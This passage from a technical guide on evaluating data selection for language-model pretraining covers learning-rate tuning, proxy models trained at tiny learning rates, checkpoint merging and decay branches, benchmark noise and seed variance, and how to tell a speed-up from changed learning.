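There is evidence that a shared learning rate often does little harm. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models and fitted a formula for the best learning rate that uses only the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

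$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307}$$

Combined with a similar formula for batch size, it came within 0.25 percent of the lowest loss found on three very different data mixes, one of them 57 percent code. At a loss of 2.3 nats, that is about 0.006 nats. An error of this size hardly matters if the two arms differ by 0.1 nats, but it could decide the comparison if they differ by 0.01 nats.

The formula is also limited for work on data selection because Li, Zheng and colleagues judged settings by training loss, which doesn't establish the best rate for predicting other text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, found that changing the validation text substantially changed the predicted best rate.

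### Why the ranking can flip

Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the reversal by extending the first-order formula for utility by one term. Let $g$ be the average gradient of a dataset, $g_V$ the gradient of the validation loss and $H$ the Hessian of that loss. One plain gradient step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta L_V \approx -\eta \langle g_V, g \rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

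The first term is the gradient alignment that utility scores estimate. The second arises because the loss curves, so a large step can overshoot. Noise in the batches adds to the second term. If $\Sigma$ describes how much the gradients of individual documents vary and $B$ is the batch size, the expected fall in loss is

$$\eta a - \frac{\eta^2}{2} c, \qquad a = \langle g_V, g \rangle, \qquad c = g^\top H g + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}$$

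where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Doubling the learning rate doubles the benefit from alignment but quadruples the cost of curvature and noise. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking.

| | $a$ | $c$ | Fall in loss at $\eta = 0.02$ | Fall in loss at $\eta = 0.1$ | Best $\eta$ | Fall in loss at best $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1.0 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
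| Dataset B | 0.8 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

Dataset A is better aligned with the validation text and lowers validation loss more at the low learning rate. Dataset B lowers it more at the high rate, and also when each dataset is trained at its own best rate. The best rate is $a/c$, which lowers the loss by $a^2/2c$, where $a$ measures alignment and $c$ reflects curvature and noise. The ranking at tuned rates therefore depends on all three, while the ranking at a very low rate depends only on alignment.

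### A tiny learning rate for proxy models

Developers often choose between datasets by training a small proxy model on each, then training a large model on the dataset that produced the best proxy. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that they should choose the dataset that would produce the best large model after its training settings have been tuned for that dataset. Because tuning a proxy for every dataset takes a lot of compute, they propose training all the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$.

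The researchers tested this on 23 data recipes, or ways of putting together a training set. Ten mixed sources from the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. Six combined higher-rated and lower-rated web text, four applied stricter repetition filters to DCLM, and three were existing web collections. The models had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. For the large models, the researchers searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decays for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

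The measure of success was the rank correlation between the proxy's ordering of the recipes and the tuned large model's. When the large model was GPT2-Large, with 774 million parameters, the correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and rose above 0.92 for all three proxy models at rates below $10^{-4}$. The correlation exceeded 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter GPT2 and a tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The paper's introduction gives the learning rate for that result as $10^{-5}$, but the caption of the corresponding figure says $10^{-6}$. Both are in the recommended range, so the advice is the same, but it would be worth trying both when repeating the experiment.

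Using a proxy trained at a standard learning rate to choose a recipe could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 nats above the best available. Rankings from proxies trained at tiny learning rates also varied less between random seeds and settled early. With a 70-million-parameter proxy, the correlation was above 0.95 after 3,000 of about 11,000 steps.

All these runs passed over their data only once, so the results may not hold for a filter strict enough to force repetition. When Wang and Kanamori repeated text derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but a loss 0.139 nats higher at 80 million. They didn't use tiny learning rates, so we don't know whether those would have prevented the reversal.

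The method also predicts only the order of the datasets. It doesn't estimate how far apart two tuned large models will be, which researchers need to know to measure a speed-up.

Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the method, but it applies to random-feature models, which are two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate small enough, datasets rank in the same order as they would for an infinitely wide network. The proof assumes enough training steps for the model to come close to its final state, whereas real proxy runs at tiny learning rates stop long before that. It also assumes that every dataset covers all possible inputs, but a filter can remove some kinds of text completely.

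### Why this test may favour utility scores

A proxy model trained at a tiny learning rate ranks datasets largely by gradient alignment, which most utility scores are also designed to increase. A selector that chose between the two invented datasets by alignment would pick A, and a tiny-rate proxy would also rank A higher, although B is better after tuning. This agreement would confirm only that the selector had found well-aligned text. The risk of being misled this way is greatest when the validation text resembles the target set.

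Wang, Wu and colleagues summed the inner products of training and validation gradients over the first 2,000 steps. At small learning rates, these sums ranked the recipes almost identically for small and large models, with a correlation above 0.98. The small model's sums also correlated with the tuned large model's results, at about 0.88.

Alignment is therefore informative about ordinary datasets. But none of the 23 recipes selected documents by their gradients, and a measure that is reliable on ordinary datasets can become less so when a selector optimises for it. Fan and Jaggi's runs with a target resembling the pool give reason for caution, because the benefits predicted for single steps didn't add up to a better model.

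Redundant data is one reason a test at a tiny learning rate could mislead. The model changes so little after training on one document that a near-copy still looks almost as useful.

A rough calculation shows that the 125-million-parameter GPT2 changes little at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It trained for about 19,000 steps, and AdamW usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a parameter can move by at most about 0.02 over the whole run. That is similar to the spread of GPT2's random starting values. Such a run can't show whether the model would later memorise repeated text, or whether some documents become useful only once it has learned more.

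Small proxy models trained at tiny learning rates are still useful for narrowing down candidate filters, especially if researchers test the proxies on text unlike the target set. Comparing a model trained on selected data with the random baseline requires full training of both at normal, tuned learning rates.

### How well small models predict larger ones

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public test of small-model rankings. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, with three random seeds and 100 training tokens per parameter. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark results at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

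For about 80 percent of pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better large model, whereas guessing would be right for 50 percent. Each small run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a large one, because parameters and tokens both shrink to 0.15 of their size ($0.15^2 \approx 0.02$). The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions were wrong. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

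The 80 percent figure can be compared roughly with the correlations reported by Wang, Wu and colleagues. If results follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to ordering about 78 percent of pairs correctly, and 0.95 to about 90 percent. Their proxies trained at standard learning rates were therefore about as reliable as DataDecide's or worse, and tiny learning rates could remove roughly half of the errors.

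A utility-based selection and a matched random baseline may be harder to rank than the average pair in DataDecide, because two samples from one pool are likely to be more alike than two separate corpora. Random variation matters more when the pair is close. Even at 1 billion parameters, runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tasks.

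Reliability also depends on the benchmark. ARC-Easy gave useful predictions with very small models, while HellaSwag needed far more compute. For some tasks, it helped to measure the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. With this measure, predictions for two programming benchmarks went from almost useless to correct for about 80 percent of pairs, although those for common mathematics benchmarks remained close to chance. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), benchmarks with more signal relative to their noise gave more reliable predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text correlates poorly with performance on tasks, so it isn't a safe substitute for benchmarks.

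DataDecide used the same training settings for every corpus at each model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues object that the corpora that ranked best at 1 billion parameters may have done so because they suited those settings. The 80 percent figure measures how well small runs predict large runs when neither is tuned for its corpus. Small runs could predict the results of tuned large models more or less accurately. The best filter can also change with compute, and a ranking at a single small size cannot show this.

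### Tuning both arms equally

A fair comparison gives each arm the same chance to find good settings:

1. Before training, choose the learning rates to try and the text that will decide between them. Five rates, each twice the one before, cover a sixteenfold range. The middle one can come from a published formula or from earlier runs.
2. Train both arms at all five rates, with the same random seeds.
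3. If either arm does best at the edge of the range, extend the range in that direction for both.
4. Retrain each arm at its best rate with several new seeds, and compare only these new runs.

The number of attempts has to be equal because the best of several runs looks good partly by luck. If five rates are equally good and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, the best of five runs will on average have a loss about 0.006 nats lower than a typical run. Retraining with new seeds removes this advantage from the final comparison.

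The tuning text should be separate from the target set and the final test text. It should combine text like the target with general text, in proportions fixed in advance. Tuning only on text like the target might lead researchers to choose a rate that improves the target loss but makes the model worse on other text.

If either arm repeats its data, the search should include at least two values of weight decay. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which gives about 3.2 times the usual value for ten passes. In their runs, however, twice the usual value worked better than three times.

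Researchers should also report the results at every shared learning rate. If the selected arm does better at all five, its lead is unlikely to depend on the choice of rate. If it does better only at the rate developers normally use for random text, the tuned comparison deserves more weight.

Most of the search can use small models. Training a 125-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens takes 1/64 of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion, so all ten runs in step 2 would take about 16 percent of the compute of one large run. Li, Zheng and colleagues' formula predicts that the best learning rate for the larger model is about 0.43 times that for the smaller one. This factor may differ between selected and random text, so both large arms should also include runs at one rate above the predicted value and one below it.

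When a selector chooses documents during training, changing the learning rate also changes which documents it picks. In OPUS, for example, utility scores are proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate has the same direct effect on sampling as halving the temperature, unless the program rescales the scores. Researchers should adjust the temperature to keep selection equally strict, and rerun the selector at each learning rate instead of reusing a saved list of documents.

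## Measuring at intermediate checkpoints

Most of the loss profiles used to distinguish a speed-up from a reallocation come from the middle of training, before the learning rate has finished decaying. Benchmark scores at that stage also depend partly on when the checkpoint was saved.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint is not a finished model

While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep moving around a good solution without settling into it. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how much this raises the loss. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and each gradient contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A step of plain gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta h$ and adds noise with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2$. The variance $v$ of $\theta$ stops changing when

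$$v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h}$$

if $\eta h$ is small. The average loss is then above its minimum by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}hv \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

Halving the learning rate halves this excess, which is roughly why learning-rate decay lowers the loss so sharply. Training at a low rate from the start wouldn't help, because the model would learn too slowly.

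Real models behave similarly. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss along a straight line between a model's parameters before and after learning-rate decay. The loss fell smoothly along this line, so decay seems to move the model towards the bottom of a valley it is already in.

Checkpoints from two runs at the same step are comparable only if the runs' learning-rate schedules match. The widely used cosine schedule spreads the decay over the whole planned run, so the learning rate at any step depends on when the run will end. When Hägele and colleagues trained models for several different lengths, the best model at each length was the one whose schedule ended there. Suppose the selected run is planned for 50 billion tokens and the random baseline for 100 billion, and both schedules end at 10 percent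 of the peak rate. At 50 billion tokens, the selected run has finished and its rate has fallen to 10 percent of the peak, while the baseline is halfway through and its rate is still at 55 percent.

A speed-up compares two runs at different steps, so it can be misleading even when their learning-rate schedules match. Suppose both runs follow the same 100-billion-token cosine schedule, and a researcher measures when the selected model reaches the baseline's final loss. The learning rate has fully decayed by the baseline's final checkpoint, but not by the selected model's earlier ones. The selected model will therefore reach that loss later than it would have on a shorter schedule, and the speed-up will look too small.

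The excess loss also depends on $\sigma^2$, which can differ between the arms. The softmax weights in an earlier example nearly doubled the gradient noise. Suppose that halfway through training, the excess is 0.05 nats for the random run and 0.10 nats for the reweighted run. If the reweighted model would finish 0.04 nats better, it would look 0.01 nats worse at this checkpoint.

Benchmark scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Answers to individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late into training, and larger models were no steadier than smaller ones. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.6 points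 for the overall score but 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions.

### Decay branches

The most direct remedy is to finish the model at each point of interest:

1. Train the main run with a warm-up and then a constant learning rate. At each planned branch point, save the optimiser's state and the position in the data as well as the parameters.
2. From that checkpoint, start a side run that lowers the learning rate to zero.
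3. Evaluate the model at the end of the side run, and record the tokens used in the branch as part of its training.
4. Continue the main run from the checkpoint saved before the decay, at the full learning rate.

Hägele and colleagues found that holding the learning rate constant, then decaying it over the last 20 percent of steps, matched a well-tuned cosine schedule for a model with 210 million parameters. The two schedules also performed about equally for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with average benchmark scores of 46.2 and 46.3 percent. Longer decays helped little more. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps came close to the cosine result.

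The shape of the decay matters slightly. Multiplying the peak rate by $1 - \sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the fraction of the branch completed, gave a consistently lower loss than a linear decay. Letting the cosine schedule fall to zero instead of 10 percent of the peak also improved the loss, but it lowered the average benchmark score from 46.3 to 45.9 percent. That drop may be due to chance, but both arms should still end at the same rate.

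Branches take less compute than separate runs. Suppose a researcher wants finished models at 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens, with the decay taking up the last 20 percent of each model's tokens. The branches start at 10, 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens and use 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 billion. The main run stops at 80 billion, so the main run and branches together use 117.5 billion tokens per arm. Four separate runs would use 187.5 billion.

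Each branch should keep training on its own arm's data, selected or random, because switching to better text during the decay can improve a model by itself, which would confuse the comparison. In an OPUS branch, the program has to rescale the utility scores, or sampling will become almost uniform as the learning rate approaches zero.

### Checkpoint merging

Merging approximates a decay branch without further training. It averages the parameters of the last $N$ saved checkpoints, entry by entry:

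$$\hat\theta_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\theta_{T-i}$$

Here $T$ counts saved checkpoints. The merged model is used only for evaluation, and training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, explain why this should work. They treat each checkpoint as an ideal set of parameters plus random noise with variance $\Sigma$. If the noise in different checkpoints is independent, the average has variance $\Sigma/N$. If the average correlation between pairs of checkpoints is $\bar\rho$, the variance is

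$$\frac{\Sigma}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Averaging over five checkpoints reduces the noise variance to 20 percent of its original value if the noise is independent across checkpoints, but only to 44 percent if the pairwise correlation is 0.3. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that checkpoints several billion tokens apart are almost independent. Checkpoints in a short experiment may be much closer together, so this assumption needs checking.

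Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how merging imitates learning-rate decay. Each checkpoint equals the oldest one in the window plus all the updates made since. In an equal average of four checkpoints, the updates between the first and second appear in three of the four, so they count at three-quarters strength. The next updates count at one-half and the last at one-quarter, as they would if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. More generally, if checkpoint $j$ has weight $c_j$, the updates leading up to checkpoint $i$ have strength

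$$w_i = \sum_{j \ge i} c_j$$

A researcher can therefore choose the decay curve first and compute the weights from it with $c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}$. The imitation is imperfect because all those updates come from training at the high learning rate. A real decay would have changed the path of the parameters and the later gradients.

Tian and colleagues tested this on a model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.4 billion for each token. At five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, they compared a merge of four checkpoints with a real decay run of 100 billion tokens, and the benchmark results were close each time. In a later comparison on high-quality text, the merged model had a better average score (63.95 against 62.67) but a slightly higher loss (0.697 against 0.675). If one arm's model is merged and the other's is decayed, a gap of that size in their loss profiles may come entirely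 from this difference in method. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging during constant-rate training lowered the loss considerably, but not as far as a real decay.

When checkpoints were merged, the length of training they covered affected results more than the number of checkpoints. Within a fixed window of 80 billion tokens, Tian and colleagues got average scores of 60.3 from a single checkpoint, 62.8 from two, 63.4 from four and 63.8 from eight, with no further improvement from sixteen.

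The largest documented use of checkpoint merging in place of decay runs is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token. The model trained on 25 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate from the end of warm-up until 20 trillion. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and merged checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. During the constant phase, the best merge beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on the average of 12 benchmarks. NVIDIA estimates that comparable decay runs, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, would have used about 4 trillion tokens, or 16 percent of the training compute.

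NVIDIA picked the best of the three windows at every point, which favours scores that are high by chance. This is harmless for monitoring one run, but researchers comparing two arms should fix the window beforehand. Merging also has limits as a substitute for long decays. On a smaller model, merges that imitated decays of about 500 billion tokens did better than real decays, but those that imitated 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not.

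### Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints

A still simpler remedy is to evaluate several neighbouring checkpoints and average their scores. This needs no extra training and works even if only the scores were saved, but each checkpoint needs a separate evaluation.

Averaging the checkpoints' losses reduces the jumps without removing the excess loss. In the one-parameter model, each checkpoint's loss is on average $\eta\sigma^2/4$ above the minimum, so the average of their losses is too. Merging $N$ independent checkpoints before measuring the loss lowers the excess to $\eta\sigma^2/4N$. Nishida and colleagues derive that the two methods give about the same score, but their derivation ignores curvature, which is the source of merging's advantage. In practice, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that a merged model could outscore every checkpoint in its window.

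Averaged scores also lag behind current ones. If accuracy rises by 0.2 points per checkpoint, the average over the last five checkpoints is 0.4 points below the current accuracy. When one arm is improving faster than the other, its average lags further, which makes its lead look smaller.

| Remedy | Extra training | Reduces jumps | Removes the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay branch | About a fifth of the tokens up to each point | Yes | Yes |
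| Merging | None | Yes | Partly |
| Averaging scores | None | Yes | No |

### How much steadier the measurements become

Wang, Tian and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how steadily a model's score rose during training. It compares every pair of checkpoints, and is 1 if the later one always scores higher and 0 if it does so half the time. They tested mathematics with GSM8K and MATH, and programming with HumanEval and MBPP. They also combined merging with Pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 sampled answers is right. The table gives the average correlation for a model with 8 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active for each token.

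| Method | Rank correlation of score with training step |
|---|---|
| Single checkpoint, one answer | 0.652 |
| Merging five checkpoints | 0.733 |
| Pass@16 | 0.722 |
| Both | 0.808 |

In a pair of checkpoints, the later one scored higher about 83 percent of the time with the original method and 90 percent with both changes. The improvement was uneven, and merging alone lowered the correlation on HumanEval from 0.378 to 0.310. The uncertainty is also large. For a 1-billion-parameter model, using both changes raised the HumanEval correlation from 0.133 (95 percent interval −0.31 to 0.57) to 0.492 (0 to 0.89).

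This measure assumes that the model improves throughout training. If a selected model gets steadily worse at a task, its correlation will be low or negative even if the measurements are precise. Researchers looking for reallocation shouldn't choose a method or drop a benchmark just because doing so makes the curves rise more smoothly.

Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit of Pass@16 to lower variance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each problem still gives a single yes-or-no result. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 28 percent of the time. Over 100 such problems, single answers give an expected score of 2 percent with a standard error of 1.4 points, while Pass@16 gives 28 percent with a standard error of 4.5 points. The noise is larger, but the score is much further from zero. Pass@16 doesn't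 suit multiple-choice tests, because repeated guessing would soon find the right option.

The same study tested whether scores after pre-training predict the order of models after fine-tuning. It measured the ranking-reversal rate, which is the share of model pairs whose order flips. For 12 small models, the rate was 50 percent (33 of 66 pairs) with single answers, no better than chance, and 22.7 percent (15 pairs) with Pass@16. The improvement came from Pass@16, not from merging. Because the 12 models differed only in their learning-rate schedules over the last 10 percent of pre-training, many pairs may have been almost equally good, and the experiment can't show how often models trained on different data would change order.

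A test more relevant to data selection compared three models, one trained on mathematical text, one on code and one on general knowledge. The models' ranking changed repeatedly during training when single checkpoints were scored, but after each model's checkpoints were merged, each model was clearly ahead on the benchmarks that matched its data.

### Signal, noise and loss-based measures

A benchmark is useful for comparing datasets if the differences between models are large relative to the jumps between checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* defines both quantities. For a set of models with scores $m_j$ and mean score $\bar m$,

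$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}$$

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by this noise.

Over the last 30 training checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, ARC-Challenge scores spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A developer who reports only the last checkpoint could therefore gain or lose half a point by stopping slightly earlier.

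The researchers then repeated the small-to-large test from *DataDecide*, using its models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the share of correct predictions was 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well. Averaging scores over the final checkpoints of the small and large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for the average of all 30 tasks.

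The ratios would probably be lower for a comparison between a model trained on selected data and its random baseline, because those two are likely to differ less than the most extreme pair among 25 corpora, while the noise stays about the same.

Loss-based measures usually have a much better ratio than accuracy. The study used bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Bits per byte reflects every change in that probability, while accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The table shows results for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, along with the share of dataset pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked correctly.

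| Benchmark | Ratio with usual score | Ratio with bits per byte | Correct order with usual score (%) | Correct order with bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |

The study's definition scores the small and large models with the same measure, so the last column shows that bits per byte at one size predicts bits per byte at another. It doesn't show that the dataset with the better figure will produce more right answers. A model can also raise the probability of the correct answer while raising that of a wrong one even more. For both reasons, accuracy is still worth recording.

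### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points from one checkpoint to the next. The variances of two independent scores add up, so the difference between one checkpoint from each arm has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.7$$

Two equally good arms would still differ by a point or more in about one comparison in six. Averaging five independent checkpoints from each arm lowers the standard deviation of their difference from 0.71 to $0.71/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.32$ points.

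That calculation leaves out variation between runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters or the order of the data, end up as different models. Every checkpoint in a run shares that run's luck, so averaging more of them doesn't remove it. If the seed-to-seed standard deviation is $\sigma_s$, the checkpoint noise is $\sigma_c$, and each arm has $R$ runs with $n$ checkpoints averaged in each, then

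$$\text{SD of the difference} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}\right)}$$

With both standard deviations at 0.5 points, the results are as follows:

| Runs per arm | Checkpoints averaged in each run | SD of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |

Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so going from five to twenty hardly helps, and a lead at ten successive checkpoints of one pair of runs isn't ten separate pieces of evidence. Adding two runs per arm does help, but with three runs per arm the researcher has to estimate the variation from only six results. The difference must therefore be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 1.2 points, to pass the usual 95 percent test.

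Seed variation affects loss as well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 nats when both the starting parameters and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. When both change, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012 nats, so a lead of 0.01 nats would be weak evidence of a real difference, though larger runs may vary less.

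Those figures also show that either source of randomness alone produces nearly the full variation. Giving both arms the same starting parameters is sensible, but it may remove little of the noise, because different training data will soon make the two models diverge.

In *Signal and Noise*, benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds. In tests with 20 models of 1 billion parameters each, the squared correlation between checkpoint noise and seed noise was 0.82 for seeds that set the starting parameters and 0.86 for seeds that set the data order. Checkpoint noise therefore shows which benchmarks are likely to vary most between seeds. But the two kinds of noise may differ in size, so measuring checkpoint noise can't replace repeated runs.

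Repeating training runs can change what a study concludes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. With three seeds per arm, scores on HellaSwag and LAMBADA improved every time. The effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error usually quoted for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

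A repeat of a selection experiment should redo every random step. The random baseline needs a new draw from the pool, and a learned selector needs new labels and a new predictor. If researchers only retrain the language model on the same saved documents, they will miss any variation caused by the selector.

### When accuracy starts at chance

On a hard benchmark, accuracy can stay at chance for much of training before rising. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens a Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters needed to score five points above chance. The model had already passed this threshold on HellaSwag by the first checkpoint, after about 10 billion tokens. It needed about 168 billion tokens on ARC and never reached the threshold on MMLU.

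Such a threshold can make a faster run look like one with a new ability. Suppose selection speeds up all learning by a factor of 1.5, and the baseline would pass the ARC threshold at 168 billion tokens. The model trained on selected data would pass it at 112 billion. At 120 billion tokens, that model would be above the threshold and the baseline still close to chance, although the baseline would pass the threshold 48 billion tokens later.

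Bits per byte usually helps here because it can improve while accuracy is still flat. If the two models have the same accuracy whenever they have the same loss on the benchmark's answers, what looks like a new ability may only be faster learning. The next section covers comparisons at equal loss.

Fatimah and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as a benchmark's mean score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. A four-option test on which the model always scores close to 25 percent would have a very high ratio, even though it would show nothing about learning. The definition in *Signal and Noise* avoids this problem because models that all score at chance have almost no signal.

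### What to record, and when

At every checkpoint, researchers should record:

- the loss on each kind of held-out text, using the same documents for both arms throughout
- bits per byte on the correct answers of each benchmark
- accuracy on each benchmark, along with the score expected from guessing
- the learning rate, the tokens seen so far, and the compute used for training and for scoring documents

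Saving the results for each document and question lets researchers compare the arms item by item later. The evaluations take little compute. For a model that trains on 100 billion tokens, measuring the loss on 10 million held-out tokens at each of 20 checkpoints adds less than 0.1 percent to the training compute.

Loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the main measuring points should be spaced by a constant factor, such as 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens. Each point can have a decay branch. Researchers can also save about five checkpoints just before each branch begins, for merging and for averaging scores. A reasonable initial spacing for these checkpoints is 1 percent of the tokens processed so far, which is 100 million tokens at the 10-billion mark and 800 million at the 80-billion mark. If neighbouring scores still rise and fall together after researchers subtract the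 overall trend, the checkpoints are too close together.

Five checkpoints are enough for an average but give only a rough estimate of the noise. *Signal and Noise* found that 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the noise within 20 percent on 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages. It makes sense to save 20 near the end of the constant-rate phase in at least one run. Only the checkpoints where branches begin need the optimiser's state, which for AdamW takes about twice as much space as the parameters.

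## Telling faster learning from different learning

If selecting data only speeds up training, a model trained on selected data should resemble one trained for longer on randomly chosen data. To test this, researchers can measure the first model's loss on several kinds of text, then look for a checkpoint of the random run with the same losses, training that run for longer if necessary. If a checkpoint matches, selection only sped up learning on those kinds of text. If none does, selection changed what the model learned, or at least how much it learned about each subject.

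Two kinds of text can be enough to rule out a pure speed-up, but confirming one takes more evidence, because results that match on ten kinds could still differ on an eleventh.

### DAiSy with an educational target

Fan and Jaggi's runs with 720-million-parameter models are a clear example. The target was 721 web pages that a classifier had rated at least 4 out of 5 for educational value. With a window of 16, DAiSy kept about one token in 16 from FineWeb. The table includes three models trained on random pages, one of them much smaller. Educational loss is measured on other pages with equally high ratings. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

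| Run | General web loss | Educational loss | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random FineWeb, 124M | 2.887 | 2.862 | 47.0 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Random FineWeb, 720M | 2.590 | 2.554 | 55.4 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| DAiSy, 720M | 2.821 | 2.283 | 67.2 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| Random FineWeb-Edu, 720M | 2.814 | 2.295 | 68.0 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

No checkpoint from training on random FineWeb pages can match both the DAiSy model's general loss of 2.821 and its educational loss of 2.283. The random run reaches a general loss of 2.821 before it ends, when its educational loss is still above 2.554. It could reach an educational loss of 2.283 only if training continued past the end of the run, and by then its general loss would be below 2.590. This argument assumes only that both losses keep falling as the model trains on more random pages, so it doesn't require training the longer run.

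The benchmarks show the same pattern. With training on random pages, increasing model size from 124 million to 720 million parameters raised ARC-Easy by 8.4 points, HellaSwag by 7.3 and LAMBADA by 9.1. DAiSy raised ARC-Easy by 11.8 points, left HellaSwag almost unchanged and lowered LAMBADA by 4.2. A general improvement large enough to explain the ARC-Easy gain should have raised the other two scores.

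However, the DAiSy model closely resembles the one trained on random pages from FineWeb-Edu. Their losses differ by only 0.007 nats on general text and 0.012 on educational text, and their ARC-Easy scores differ by less than a point. The DAiSy model had a lower loss on benchmark text (2.979 against 3.022). It therefore learned something different from the random baseline, but almost the same things as a model trained on the output of a ready-made educational filter.

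Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, so the variation between seeds is unknown. This hardly matters for the losses, where the gaps are 0.23 and 0.27 nats. In the repeated small runs described earlier, the difference between two single runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.012 nats. The fall on LAMBADA is less certain, because some benchmark scores vary by a couple of points between seeds, but it recurred at 124 million parameters, where the score dropped from 33.8 to 28.5 percent.

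Fan and Jaggi don't report losses on code, fiction or conversation, so the profile covers only a small part of what the model might have gained or lost. Some of the improvement may come from a writing style that the classifier scores highly, since the same classifier rated both the target pages and the held-out educational pages. Fan and Jaggi also didn't train a model on random pages with the same topic mix as DAiSy's selection, so the share of the change due to topics alone is unknown.

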